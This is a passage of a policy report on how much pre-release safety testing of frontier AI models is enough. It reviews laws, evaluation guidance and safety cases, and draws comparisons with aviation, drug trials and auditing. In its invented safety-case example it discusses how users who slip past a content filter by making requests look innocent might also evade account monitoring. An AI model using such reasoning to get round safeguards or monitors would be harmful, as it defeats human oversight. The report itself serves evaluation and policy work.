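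Federal policy is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with selected partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

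The classified threshold measures how capable a model is, so it does not show whether anyone tested the safeguards enough. Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to train for, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing gaps in them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. Liu proposes involving federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

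### Technical guidance

Technical standards could supply the detail that these laws leave out. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but not red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results.

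Within those limits, the network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, keep full logs, and agree on the experiments before they start working with the model. It also advises them to use separate questions for improving their test setup and for producing the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the result.

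With this separation, only 120 to 180 of the 600 prompts in the invented campaign would count towards the result. If there were no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be between 1.7% and 2.5%, instead of 0.5%. That limit is weaker but more trustworthy, because the developer could not have adjusted the setup to suit those prompts. A developer with many thousands of prompts could keep a larger share for the result.

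The guidance tells evaluators to use power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of test items. Power analysis calculates how many items are needed for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size, but the evaluator still has to decide what size matters. The network also leaves open what evaluators should prioritize when they lack the resources to do everything, as is usual for a small firm with a week of access.

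The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has deliberately avoided specifics. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing and evaluation proposes common terms and a framework for choosing methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly" for detailed technical rules. It says that the number of situations worth testing grows explosively with a system's complexity, while evaluators have limited time. NIST planned to submit a later draft to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose members would decide what to do with it.

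The ISO and IEC committee on AI has also taken up red teaming, as part 7 of its 42119 series on testing AI systems. NIST notes that people in AI use the term "red teaming" inconsistently, so a shared procedure would help buyers compare two firms' work. But following a recognised procedure shows how testers worked, not whether they did enough.

The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | What it mainly governs | Closest it comes to a rule on "enough" |
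|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Process and reporting | 20 business days, as an example |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Access and evaluator conduct | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reporting | The developer's own published framework |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluator conduct | Under SB 813, methods the auditor proposes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Process, for cyber abilities only | A secret threshold for the model's ability |
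| International network's guidance | Process | Power analysis "where possible" |
| NIST's outline | Process | None |

### What developers' own frameworks promise

SB 53 enforces developers' own safety frameworks, and the EU Code lets developers define acceptable risk in theirs, so much depends on what those frameworks contain. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

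Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattack. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

The scores reflect companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. But Stelling and colleagues explain what a framework would need before a test result could show that a safeguard was good enough. The developer sets a tolerable level of risk and a measurable threshold for the safeguard, then uses a model of how the harm could happen to show that a safeguard meeting the threshold keeps the risk tolerable.

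Suppose a developer requires its filter to withstand 200 hours of attack by expert red teamers, and it does. This shows that the filter met the threshold against those experts, but not that 200 hours was the right threshold. A developer that has never defined how much risk is tolerable has no basis for choosing 200 hours over 20 or 2,000.

### Fields that do have a rule

Engineers who write software for airliners follow a standard called DO-178C. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, it requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the landing gear is up, the aircraft is low and it is slow. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different one false each time.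 A similar rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations and needs only 11 tests.

The standard also helps engineers find missing tests. They write tests from the software's requirements, then check which code those tests did not run. Code that did not run means someone forgot a test, forgot to write down a requirement, or left in code that serves no purpose. This works because the software has written requirements and a finite set of decisions, and a language model has neither.

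Researchers in a drug trial are expected to justify the number of patients in advance, usually by showing that the trial has an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 7%, for example, they need about 1,350 patients in each of two groups.

AI testers can do the same arithmetic, as Kaur's sample sizes for harmful answers show. But they haven't agreed on which failure rate matters, and they have no defined population from which to draw prompts. Unlike drug trials, they also have to account for attackers who search for failures and tell others how to find more. Drug trials still miss rare harms. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 3,000 patients has could still affect 1 in 1,000, so regulators continue to watch for side effects after approval.

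Financial auditing has the closest thing to a rule that AI testing could adopt soon, because it relies on judgement. International standards require auditors to gather "sufficient appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. Auditors need more evidence where they see a higher risk of error, but they can't compensate for weak evidence by gathering more of it. By the same principle, testing a model on a thousand near-identical prompts would not make up for leaving a language untested.

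Financial auditors have more to support this judgement than AI evaluators do, however. Accounting rules define what correct accounts look like, and auditors decide how large an error must be to matter. They can check a company's records against its bank's, and look for unrecorded debts by examining payments made after the year ended. Licensing bodies and courts can punish an auditor who stopped too soon. AI evaluators can check a log against server records, but they have no comparable outside record for finding harms that nobody thought of. California's new laws begin to establish a profession of AI evaluation but do not yet define what it should count as sufficient evidence.

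### Arguing for safety instead of completing a list

A developer can also defend a release with a safety case, like those OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments in safety cases for frontier AI: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The EU Code similarly requires the developer to give a detailed justification for accepting the risk and to state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

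Suppose the invented campaign's developer claims that releasing its model will not enable a criminal with no hacking experience to break into a hospital's computers. The model has the skill to help, so the claim depends on safeguards. A short safety case might look like this (all figures invented):

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a critic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the help a novice would need | 600 prompts in this harm area and no harmful answers | Do the prompts resemble a month of determined attempts? |
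| If the novice gets past the filter, monitoring closes the account in time | Monitoring caught 45 of 50 staff posing as attackers | Had any of the 50 got past the filter? |
| The novice has no other route to the same help | Staff and outside experts listed the routes they could think of | Who looked, and what did they know? |

"We looked and found nothing" appears twice in this argument. In the first row, it is a measured result with a sample size and an upper limit. In the third row, the developer claims to have considered every route, but finding nothing there means only that it could think of no others. Sending more prompts to the filter cannot support that claim, however many are sent.

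The critic's second question shows how the argument can reveal a missing test. The 600 clean prompts cannot rule out that a novice who keeps trying for a month has a 40% chance of getting past the filter. If monitoring then misses 10% of the people who get past it, the overall chance of success is 40% × 10% = 4%. But suppose the filter had stopped all 50 of the staff who posed as attackers. Monitoring may have caught them because of their many blocked requests. Someone who gets past the filter by making requests look innocent may evade monitoring the same way. If monitoring misses half of such people, the overall chance is 40% × 50% = 20%.

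The safety case depends on the filter and the monitoring working together, so the developer needs to test the monitoring against people who have already got past the filter. A checklist that lists the two separately might not include this test.

A safety case can also make a bad argument look respectable, because the developer who writes it wants a certain conclusion. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A contractor had recently produced a safety case for it, and a second firm had served as independent adviser. In the official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and said that the adviser had failed to check the work properly. He also blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years with a clean record, which in effect meant that people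 treated the safety case as paperwork.

Reviewers therefore need the time, access and motivation to challenge the argument. Even with a safety case, someone must decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough, but a reader can at least see which claim each doubt affects.

### Whether to fix a standard now

One argument against a fixed standard is that tests quickly go out of date. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a rule based on that test could not show whether the next model was more dangerous. Publishing a list of required tests also lets developers train for them, and according to the international network's guidance, training on even a benchmark's format may raise a model's score. Developers can also treat the required tests as all they need to do, and cite the official list when anyone asks for more.

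A standard adopted too early could also make weak audits look officially approved. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would create distrust. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach in an earlier version of SB 813, but warned lawmakers not to set expectations too early about who certifies a company's good faith.

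The best argument for setting a standard now is that developers already decide when to stop testing, often based on the launch date. A developer that tests for another month gives its rivals a month's lead, so even a careful one has a reason to stop early. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage. Without one, developers may all lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's weaker safeguards could justify another's. Supporters can also argue that a crude minimum is useful even if its details are wrong. Twenty business days is a rough figure, but an evaluator offered only three could cite it to ask for more time.

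Industry may supply some of the detail. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. The foundation intends to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. Developers know a great deal about testing their own models, but if they have the most influence over the criteria, the criteria may end up matching what they already do.

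The two sides disagree less about test conditions than about the tests themselves. A list of prompts may be useless within a year. Requirements for test conditions should last much longer, and a model cannot learn to pass them. These include giving an auditor the plan before testing, counting every attempt, publishing the dates of access, and retesting after a change. Regulators could set these requirements now and let evaluators keep changing the tests and keep some of them secret.

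They could also require each developer to declare its own stopping rule before testing starts. For example, a developer might promise to continue until two outside teams have each gone ten working days without finding a new kind of serious failure. In the invented campaign, testers were still finding nearly two new kinds of failure a day at the end. If even a few of those were serious, the developer would have had to keep testing after day 15. Under SB 53, a developer that put this rule in its published framework could be fined for stopping early. The rule would still depend on the testers' skill, and they could satisfy it by not looking very hard. But outsiders could compare developers' rules, and they would know before the results came in what each developer had agreed was enough.
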